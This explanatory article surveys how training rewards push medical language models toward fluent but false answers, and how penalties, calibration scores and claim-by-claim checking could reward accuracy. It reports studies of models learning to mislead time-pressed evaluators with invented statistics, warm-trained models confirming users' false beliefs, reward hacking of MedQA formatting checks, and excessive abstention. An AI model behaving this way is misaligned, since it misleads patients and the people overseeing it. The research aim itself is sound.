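# Rewarding factual accuracy over fluency in medical AI

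## Why training rewards fluent answers

A large language model produces text by predicting one word after another. Patients ask these models health questions, and developers build versions that explain diagnoses or draft radiology reports. The later stages of training adjust a model to increase its reward, a number that often depends more on how an answer reads than on whether it is true. Researchers have therefore proposed rewards that depend more on factual accuracy, such as penalties for wrong guesses, checks of individual claims against evidence, and grading lists written by physicians.

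Suppose that a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. A model could produce this:

> Yes, ibuprofen is a sensible choice here. It works on inflammation in the joint, while warfarin works on clotting, so the two do not interfere. Take tablets with food, stay within the dose on the packet, and see your doctor if the knee pain lasts longer than a week.

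Or it could produce this:

> No. Ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. Ask your pharmacist about paracetamol instead.

The plain answer is right, but the polished one is wrong and could put the patient in hospital. Americans call paracetamol acetaminophen.

The polished answer is more fluent, meaning that it reads better in grammar, structure, tone and apparent confidence, whether or not it is true. Accuracy is the share of a set of questions that a model answers correctly. Truthfulness is more demanding, because it requires a model to give correct answers where possible and admit uncertainty instead of asserting something false. A model that guesses at every question can score higher on accuracy than a more truthful one, since some of its guesses will be correct. Faithfulness is whether the cited evidence supports what the answer says. The plain answer would be unfaithful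 if it cited a leaflet on hay fever, even though it is true. An answer that correctly reported an outdated guideline would be faithful but could well be false.

### Next-word prediction

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns from a vast body of text to give a high probability to whatever word comes next. The text doesn't label sentences as true or false, so pretraining favours whatever resembles the text. That is probably a fairly good guide for warfarin and ibuprofen, since many leaflets and web pages carry the same warning. It is less reliable for facts that the text states once or never.

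Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. A hallucination, in this literature, is a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support. The proof turns the production of text into a sorting task. Take a pile of plausible statements, half of them from valid text and half of them random errors, and try to tell which are valid. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The theorem then ties the two tasks together:

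$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the pile it sorts wrongly, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their probability in real text. Next-word training pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its fit by rescaling its probabilities. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is small too. If nothing in the data helps to sort true birthdays from false ones, the model must get many of them wrong.

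Language models learn to write fluently with few errors because spelling, grammar and politeness follow patterns that recur throughout the training text. One-off details follow no such pattern, so a pretrained model can write a flawless sentence containing a date it has no way of knowing. In their earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

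An invented example shows how often this should happen. Suppose patients must wait a certain number of days between stopping a heart drug, zelmaridine, and starting an antifungal, corbazole, and the only source for the number is a single case report. Suppose also that the training text contains a million such statements about pairs of drugs, and that 300,000 of them concern a pair that appears nowhere else in the text. The share of these one-off facts, here 30%, is called the singleton rate. The argument rests on an estimator devised by Alan Turing, in which the share of a sample that appears exactly once is a good estimate of the share of future draws that will be new. So roughly 30% of future questions about waiting times will concern pairs that the text never covered. Because the text nearly always gives a number, a model that imitates it will give a number for those pairs too.

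The exact bound of Kalai and colleagues is somewhat weaker than "30% of facts, 30% of errors". With $\text{sr}$ for the singleton rate, $|E_c|$ for the number of wrong answers to question $c$, and $N$ for the number of training statements, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

With a hundred wrong day counts for each pair, a million statements and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.30 − 0.02 − 0.118, so the error rate is at least 16%. With a hundred million statements, it would be at least 26%. For a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, the bound would be uninformative.

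A more serious reservation for medicine is that the theorem assumes the right answers are random and independent from one question to the next. Birthdays come close to that, but drug interactions often do not. Many occur because the same liver enzyme breaks down both drugs, and a model can learn that pattern. The singleton argument should apply to the remaining interactions, which nobody could have predicted from the pharmacology. Rarity is also not the only cause of error. Models have been notorious for inventing references, even though publications tend to appear many times in training text. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to the poor fit of the models.

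None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The later stages of training could teach it to do so, but exam-style grading discourages this by giving no credit for "I don't know".

### What raters approve

The usual next step is preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters judge answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Kalai and colleagues note that RLHF and related methods have reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in model output, presumably because raters recognise them. A pharmacist would also reject the polished warfarin answer immediately, but a rater with no medical training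 and only a few minutes for the task has little to judge except how the answer is written.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure the effects of this training. They distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a hurried human approves it, and whether the reward model predicts approval. Training directly raises only the predicted approval. In their main task, a small model, Llama-2-7B, read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, all native English speakers, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned more money for correct decisions. In a parallel task, ten students spent up to ten minutes evaluating each program that a coding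 model had written.

After RLHF, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the reading task, from 46.7% to 70.2% with one built on general chatbot preferences, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. Before RLHF, the arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, defending one option at the start and the other at the end. Afterwards, they were consistent and supported the wrong option with invented statistics or selective quotation.

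In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind these numbers and concluded that major bugs had made the training set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, reran it, and found no evidence for the original claim. They explicitly do not dispute the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original study therefore seems to be weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. It is perhaps better evidence that people under time pressure will accept a fluent but wrong argument, since the criticism is mainly about how the models were trained. Neither task was medical.

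Training for manner can also damage the content of answers directly, without fooling any rater. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report that chatbots trained to sound warmer became up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to confirm a user's false belief. According to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), the study, published in *Nature* in April 2026, compared the original and warm versions of five models. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions to rewrite responses in a warmer tone while preserving every factual detail and adding very little, and to use caring language and validate the user's feelings. If the rewriting followed those instructions, the warm models made more errors even though the rewritten responses taught them nothing false.

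Training models to be warm also makes them less accurate on medical questions. Most models will call it a hoax that coughing can stop a heart attack. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a warm model might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response". Dolan (2026), in *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, also reports higher error rates on medical advice, with errors more likely when the user expresses vulnerability, as sick people often do. The 30% is an "up to" figure, not the average loss on medical questions.

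A model's wording gives users little warning that an answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 142 factual questions, asking each question once in full and once with its main referent missing (so that "Of which tribe was Geronimo a chief?" became, in effect, "Of which tribe was this chief?"). The models used hedges such as "I think" or "might" in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Of the answers without a hedge, 40.2% were wrong. The wording separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

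Most of the questions tested general knowledge. Only 28 of the 142 came from a test of clinical knowledge, and the 75.3% covers all 142. Sadi and colleagues also counted both plain statements and mild qualifiers such as "likely" as "no hedge", and only 2.1% of the wrong answers were emphatic. But the polished warfarin answer is a plain statement, and Sadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which users relied on whatever confidence a model expressed.

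### What a score does in reinforcement learning

RLHF is one kind of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces answers, a scorer gives each a number, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a model of human preferences, a program that compares the answer with a key, or a formula that counts words. RL raises whatever the scorer measures, whether or not that is a sensible thing to reward.

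A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model produces a group of answers, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Formally, answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Take four answers to the warfarin question, with invented scores from two different scorers. One gives 0 to 10 points for manner, and the other gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

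| Answer | Manner score | Advantage | Correctness score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, wrong | 8 | +0.73 | 0 | −1 |
| Plain, correct | 5 | −0.37 | 1 | +1 |
| Polished, correct | 9 | +1.10 | 1 | +1 |
| Curt, wrong | 2 | −1.46 | 0 | −1 |

Training with the manner scorer makes the dangerous answer more likely and the plain correct one less likely. This happens because the plain answer scores below its group's average, not because the scorer rewards falsehood. Training with the correctness scorer does the reverse. But if all four answers are wrong, they get the same score, so every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

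Some researchers reward form on purpose. In *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) worked with small models, which can run on a hospital's own hardware and so keep patient data private, but tend to give short, badly organised explanations. Because human preference labels are expensive, they scored answers with a formula. An answer of $n$ words earns $n/50$ for length, up to 1; the number of different words divided by $n$, for diversity; and 0.3 if it contains a sentence-ending punctuation mark. It loses 0.3 if it has fewer than five words. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 medical prompts for about 170 steps. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, an older relative of GRPO that judges an answer against a learned estimate of the expected reward instead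 of a group average.

Under this formula, the polished warfarin answer has 50 words, 42 of them different, and scores 1 + 0.84 + 0.3 = 2.14. The plain one has 16 words, all different, and scores 0.32 + 1 + 0.3 = 1.62. (Mishra and colleagues give the range of their reward as about 0.01 to 1.3, but the terms as printed can add up to 2.3.) The polished answer is wrong but scores higher, mostly because it is longer. Some rubric-based grading has the same weakness.

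The training produced the longer, more varied answers it rewarded. On 100 held-out prompts, the average answer grew from 34.2 to 62.8 tokens and from 2.1 to 4.6 sentences, and the variety of words also rose. Mishra and colleagues saw no apparent loss of factual quality, but they looked at only five prompts and used no clinicians or medical benchmark. They acknowledge that the reward does not measure medical correctness and could in theory favor long, varied and false explanations. They suggest that if the reward did no harm here, it was probably because the original model already had good medical knowledge. That is plausible, but an answer with twice as many sentences also has more room for errors that the reward would not penalize.

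Still, Mishra and colleagues had a reasonable aim. Asked about chest pain after exercise, the untrained model gave a generic warning, while the trained one listed possible causes and the signs that call for emergency care. The second answer is more useful to a patient, provided that it is correct. A reward that ignored clear wording would score the plain and polished correct answers in the table equally. But clear wording should not earn credit for a false answer. One simple fix is to award the manner points only to correct answers, which changes the four scores to 0, 5, 9 and 0. The group's average is then 3.5, so both wrong answers fall below it and both correct ones rise above it, with the polished correct answer gaining the most. This works only if the scorer can identify which answers are correct.

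## Scoring final answers so that guessing does not pay

Multiple-choice medical exams come with answer keys, so a program can easily score a model's answers. It gives 1 point if the model chose the letter in the key and 0 for anything else. Researchers call training a model on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In medicine, the questions often come from MedQA, a collection based on professional board exams.

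It is unclear how much a model learns from this reward. In a small experiment, Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on 1,000 MedQA questions. On 200 test questions, Qwen's accuracy rose from 10% to 34%, while Llama's stayed at 41%. Blind guessing among four options would give 25%, so Qwen before fine-tuning probably lost most of its points by not giving its answer in the required form. Its gain may therefore reflect better formatting more than better medical knowledge. The fine-tuning also included worked examples of the format, so it is hard to say what the reward itself contributed.

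Models can also get the point without any visible reasoning. The prompt asked for reasoning in a marked section, followed by an answer letter. In one example, about a man with itchy, watery eyes, the model wrote only that ketotifen eye drops were the most appropriate treatment in the reasoning section. In another, the model wrote its steps outside the marked section, then repeated one garbled phrase many times. According to Tarek and Beheshti, an earlier 3-billion-parameter system called Med-RLVR had shown the same two behaviors.

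They tried to stop this by subtracting points when the reasoning section resembled stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", or when too many words came before that section. Qwen's rate of violations fell from 23% to 5%, and its accuracy rose to 40%. Llama's violations on MedQA fell from 11% to 6%, still above the untrained model's 3%. On health questions from another benchmark, the Llama version trained with penalties had more violations than the version without (36% against 32%) and lower accuracy (15% against 20%). With 200 questions per test, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The violation rate also relies on the same rules as the penalties, so it leaves out any cheating those rules don't detect. Neither penalty checks whether the reasoning is sound, so a model can still give the correct letter and invent the support for it.

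Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, even for a model that follows the format perfectly. On a four-option question, a random letter earns 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. More generally, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so it beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

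Their comparison of two OpenAI models shows how misleading the resulting scores can be. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead seems to have come from guessing more often.

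### The price of a wrong answer

The classic remedy, familiar from some human exams, is to subtract points for errors. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above 0 only if $p > L/(1+L)$. Call that threshold $t$. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a chosen $t$, set the penalty at

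$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Suppose a nurse asks for a dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and hearing, for a patient whose kidneys already work poorly. The model is 80% confident of its answer. With $t = 0.5$, the penalty is 1 and answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the model should answer. With $t = 0.9$, the penalty is 9 and the expected score is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0, so it should abstain. Giving $t$ points for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentive. At $t = 0.9$, answering then has an expected score of 0.8, while abstaining scores 0.9.

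This treats abstaining as free, which in medicine it often isn't. If the model declines, a patient with a serious infection may wait while the nurse looks for a pharmacist. Let an error cost $c$ and abstaining cost $a$, both measured against the 1 point for a right answer. Answering is better when

$$p - (1-p)c > -a, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c-a}{1+c}$$

With $c = 9$ and $a = 2$, the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.7. Answering at 80% confidence still has an expected score of −1.0, but abstaining now scores −2.0, so the model should answer. If a pharmacist is immediately available, $a$ is close to zero and the model should abstain again. Where delay is at least as harmful as a wrong answer, the model should always give its best guess.

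Exam answer keys don't give values for $c$ or $a$, so somebody has to judge how bad a wrong dose is compared with an hour's delay. That judgement will depend on the drug, the patient and the time of night. The harm from abstaining also depends on how the model abstains. A reply that withholds the dose but tells the nurse whom to call, and which blood test the pharmacist will ask about, probably does less harm than a bare "I don't know".

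### Stating the penalty in the question

A model can't adjust to the stakes of a question if the penalty for errors appears only at scoring. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open-rubric" questions, which include the scoring rule. In one version, the model loses 1 point for an error, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. In another, only correct answers receive credit, so it should make its best guess. They propose this because the harm of an error depends on the context. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym is usually less serious than inventing the load limit of an elevator.

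They tested the idea in February 2026 on four models, using the SimpleQA questions and a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The table gives the score without this check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Error costs 1, not stated | Error costs 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
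| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers all four scores in the first column, so a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would reject it. With a penalty for errors, the check raises every score, whether or not the question states the penalty.

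Stating the rule also lets the models adjust without any check. When the question mentioned the penalty, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The gains in the "told to guess" column are partly due to the experiment's design. Abstaining is pointless there, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the agreement check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers.

The models adjusted too little when the penalties were high. Without the check, all four scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by refusing every question. The gentamicin example uses a penalty of 9 when delay is not penalized.

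Kalai and colleagues want these rules added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. They reviewed ten evaluations from four popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Its grading guide could still give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10, less than the 5 or 6 for a fair answer containing hallucinations. They argue that a separate hallucination test can't do much while the main benchmark scores reward guessing, since developers choose training data and methods by those scores. That seems plausible, though the experiment measured only models' scores and didn't test how developers make decisions.

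They also acknowledge as a weakness that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A patient won't add "abstain below 90%" to a question about knee pain. A hospital could set a threshold in its standing instructions, but the same number would then apply to low-risk questions about hay fever tablets and high-risk ones about gentamicin.

### Training with three outcomes

Penalties can also go directly into the training reward. In *TruthRL* (ICML 2026), Wei, Yang and colleagues gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 50% by the formula above. They compared this with a binary reward, which gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know".

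The difference matters because GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group. If the model can't answer a question and produces three wrong answers and one abstention, the binary reward gives all four −1, and equal scores provide no training signal. The three-way reward gives the wrong answers −1 and the abstention 0. Subtracting the average of −0.75 and dividing by the standard deviation gives the abstention an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, so training makes abstention more likely on similar questions.

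If the model knows the answer, the three-way reward instead discourages abstention. With three right answers and one abstention, the average reward is 0.75 and the abstention's advantage is −1.73. Abstention gets a positive advantage only when the group has more wrong answers than right ones. Under the binary reward, its advantage is negative in any group that contains a right answer and zero in every other group, so the model gradually stops abstaining. Wei and colleagues saw abstention fall to nearly zero early in training.

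They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with another language model as the verifier. These are the results when the model could also consult retrieved documents:

| Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Training reduced hallucinations from 43.5% in the untrained model to 19.4%. Compared with the binary reward, the three-way reward lowered the rate of wrong answers by 20.1 percentage points and the rate of right answers by 3.7 points. On the hardest questions, which almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the version trained with the binary reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

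None of these tests was medical. The other datasets covered general knowledge and school mathematics. The remaining error rate would also be far too high for a question like the one about gentamicin. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −9 and an abstention 0, then getting 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong gives an average of about −1.2 per question, which is worse than abstaining on every question. That is perhaps unsurprising, since the training used a penalty of only 1.

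### When models abstain too much

A common worry is that such rewards will teach a model to refuse questions it could have answered, and the results of Wei and colleagues give this some support. Averaged over four datasets, three of them not used in training, accuracy was 44.4% with the three-way reward and 52.2% with the binary one. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several linked facts, accuracy was 15.0% with the three-way reward and 26.1% with the binary one, but the three-way reward also cut wrong answers from 73.7% to 15.9%. That would be a good trade for most medical purposes, though some patients might not get a correct answer they needed.

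Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining during training. On CRAG, a reward of −0.5 produced 26.9% wrong answers and 15.4% abstentions, while +0.5 produced 15.8% wrong answers and 33.7% abstentions. They concluded that 0 was best and that +0.5 led to too much abstention. But their main measure subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts abstentions as 0, so it uses the same values as the reward they judged best. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with 0 scores 49.2. How much abstention is too much depends on the consequences of a refusal, as in the case of the nurse.

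A poor verifier can make a model abstain more often than any choice of penalties would justify. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model verifier with a simple rule-based one, the model refused almost everything. Only 3.6% of its responses were wrong, but its score of −3.6 implies that almost none were right. This is probably because fixed rules reject correct answers in unexpected wording, as when a program that looks for "paracetamol" marks "acetaminophen" as wrong. If a verifier accepts only 60% of right answers, an answer that is 80% likely to be right will be marked right only 48% of the time. With a threshold of 50%, the model would then score better by abstaining, even on a question it can usually answer. Errors in exam answer keys would have a similar effect.

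### Rewarding stated confidence

A threshold also omits information that a user may need. A nurse with a pharmacist at the next desk should treat an answer given with 80% confidence differently from a nurse without one, and the model may not know which of them is asking. If the model states that confidence with its answer, each nurse can decide how to use it. This helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

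Let $q$ be the stated confidence, and let $o$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score, written as a reward, is $-(q-o)^2$. The logarithmic score is $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that the expected score is best when the stated probability is the one actually believed. For the Brier score, the expected reward is

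$$-p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The slope of the expected reward as $q$ changes is $2(p-q)$, so the expected reward rises until $q$ reaches $p$ and then falls. The expected logarithmic score has slope $(p-q)/(q(1-q))$, so it also peaks at $q=p$.

Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. One is a simpler reward that subtracts the distance between $q$ and $o$ without squaring it. The table gives the expected rewards for a model that is really 80% sure about the gentamicin dose.

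| Stated confidence | Plain distance | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −0.16 | −0.50 |
| 99% | −0.21 | −0.20 | −0.93 |

The plain distance rewards exaggeration, while both proper scores are highest at 80%. The logarithmic score penalizes a confident error much more heavily, and the penalty grows without limit as $q$ approaches 100%.

Calibration by itself is easy to exploit. A model could give an answer that it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. Kalai and colleagues note that a model which did this every time would have no calibration error and hallucinate on every question. To prevent it, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the ordinary point for a right answer. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

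$$R = o - (q-o)^2$$

If the model states its true confidence, its expected reward is $p^2$. This is 0.64 for the gentamicin answer and 0 for a deliberately wrong one, so the most likely answer is always the best choice.

The logarithmic score would not work in this formula, because its penalties are unbounded. If the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right and it honestly reports 50% confidence, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, for a reward of 0. With the Brier score, the expected reward for the honest answer is 0.25.

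Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on questions paired with a set of paragraphs, sometimes removing the paragraphs needed for the answer. Compared with the plain right-or-wrong reward, RLCR lowered accuracy from 63.0% to 62.1% and calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

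On six other datasets, the plain reward raised calibration error from 0.40 in the untrained model to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that a typical gap of 21 points is still large. The trained model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question. The seven datasets covered general knowledge, science and mathematics, but not medicine.

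Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) report a medical result in *Rewarding Doubt*. They used the logarithmic score and avoided the problem of deliberate errors in a different way. The model first answers, then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training leaves the answer alone, and only the confidence number affects the reward. They also cut off the most extreme values because the logarithm of zero is infinite. They trained Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, where the calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and then tested it on MedQA without further training.

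On MedQA, the calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115, so the model's stated confidence was much closer to its real success rate. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 51.6% against 50.7%, which suggests the model had not learned more about medicine. The remaining calibration error was about five times as large as on trivia. On a set of common-sense questions, calibration didn't improve (the error was 0.282 before and 0.293 after).

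Low calibration error is also not enough to make confidence useful. A model that was right on half of the exam questions and gave 50% confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated, but a nurse could not tell which answers to check. The trained model's confidence separated right MedQA answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.66, up from 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. This means that a right answer would have higher confidence than a wrong one about two times in three, which is not reliable enough for a threshold of 0.9.

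### From exam questions to patients

The transfer from trivia to MedQA is encouraging, but MedQA is itself an exam. Its questions state the relevant facts clearly and offer four options, one of which is marked correct. Patients leave out relevant facts, mention irrelevant ones and may have a condition that nobody has listed as a possibility. A model that learned how confident to be from exam questions could easily be overconfident with patients.

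Even a model that read patients' accounts perfectly could be badly miscalibrated in a clinic, because exams contain a different mix of diseases. Suppose a set of symptoms is four times as common in people with a blood clot in the lung as in people without one. If half of the exam's patients have a clot, then 80% of those with the symptoms have one, and a model that estimates 80% is perfectly calibrated. In a clinic where one patient in twenty has a clot, only 17% of those with the symptoms have one, so the same estimate would be far too high even though the model's medical knowledge hadn't changed.

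A developer could correct for this by comparing the model's stated confidence with confirmed diagnoses in the clinic where doctors will use it, and adjusting that confidence. The developer would need to repeat the check for other clinics and as the mix of patients changed. They would also need a reliable record of what was wrong with each patient, which is much harder to get than the answer key to an exam.

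All of these rewards also treat an answer as either entirely right or entirely wrong. That suits a multiple-choice exam, but a useful reply to the nurse might contain a dose, a dosing interval and advice on blood tests. If the dose is right and the interval is wrong, neither +1 nor −9 is a fair score, and she can't tell from a single confidence figure which part to check.

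## Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose the model's reply to the nurse about gentamicin contains thirty statements. Twenty-nine are right, including the starting dose, how to give it and which blood tests to order. The other gives the interval between doses as 8 hours. This patient's kidneys clear the drug so slowly that she needs a much longer interval, and dosing her every 8 hours could make her lose her hearing.

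If each of thirty claims had an independent 90% chance of being right, only about 4% of answers would be entirely right. A single right-or-wrong mark would give nearly all the answers zero, leaving GRPO few differences in reward to learn from. Scoring each claim separately avoids this problem and gives this reply 29 out of 30, or 97%. But a reply whose only mistake is the year gentamicin came onto the market would also get 97%.

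### From biographies to medical questions

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, made claim-by-claim scoring a standard test. They asked chatbots for short biographies, split each one into atomic claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The score of an answer $y$ with the set of claims $A_y$ is the share that has support:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,a \text{ has support}\,]$$

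ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. The answers contained 26 to 41 claims on average, and having people check them cost about $4 per answer, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version using language models. At its best, its average scores were within two percentage points of the human ones. Close averages are less reassuring for a reward than for a ranking, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, but training uses each answer's score.

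The formula assumes that nobody disputes whether a claim has support, that all claims matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they roughly meet these conditions. Medicine often doesn't, and in the nurse's case the most obvious problem is that some claims matter more than others.

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used the score as a training signal, in a method they call FactTune. They sampled six answers to each of several hundred questions about common medical conditions, scored them against Wikipedia, and took the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which doesn't need a separate reward model. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B, FactTune reduced wrong claims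 per answer from 6.75 to 3.47 and raised correct ones from 11.75 to 12.53.

They also asked paid human checkers to grade the medical answers of a Llama 1 model. The humans found that accuracy rose from 66% to 84%, while the automatic score used in training rose from 53% to 81%, exaggerating the improvement by about half. The checkers worked from a Wikipedia article, so their figures measure agreement with Wikipedia more than clinical correctness. A follow-up, *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024), found that similar training on biographies improved biographies but did poorly on other kinds of question.

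### Baichuan-M3's fact verifier

FactTune scored its answers once, before training. In online RL, the model keeps writing new answers, so the training system has to check each one as it appears. The Chinese company Baichuan built such a system for a medical model with 235 billion parameters and described it in *Baichuan-M3* (2026). One part of the reward comes from a rubric that covers criteria such as completeness and adherence to guidelines, and the other comes from a fact verifier.

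The verifier first splits the answer into atomic claims. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so "repeat it every 8 hours" becomes "repeat gentamicin every 8 hours". The extractor drops duplicates. When an answer discusses a multiple-choice question, the extractor also ignores any wrong options the answer restates, because they would otherwise look like false claims.

GPT-5 extracts claims well but too slowly for training, so Baichuan trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate it. The small model found 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found, compared with 30.5% before this training. About 46% of the claims it extracted were not on GPT-5's list, though some may have been genuine claims that GPT-5 overlooked. The model being trained for accuracy is not penalized for a false claim that the extractor misses. If the extractor missed claims at random, there would be roughly a one-in-four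 chance that it missed the 8-hour interval.

A second model then searches clinical guidelines and other authoritative medical sources, decides when to stop searching, and labels each claim Supported, Refuted or Uncertain. The training reward penalizes Uncertain claims as much as Refuted ones, which discourages invented claims but also true ones with little documentation. For example, the model could easily label the waiting time between zelmaridine and corbazole Uncertain, because it rested on a single case report.

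One round of training can produce thousands of claims, too many to search for individually. Different answers to the same question tend to repeat the same claims, so Baichuan stores earlier verdicts in a cache. If a new claim matches an old one exactly, the system reuses the verdict. Otherwise it compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and reuses the verdict of a claim that is close enough. The share of claims with a match in the cache rose from below 40% early in training to about 80%, and outside searches fell by about 85%.

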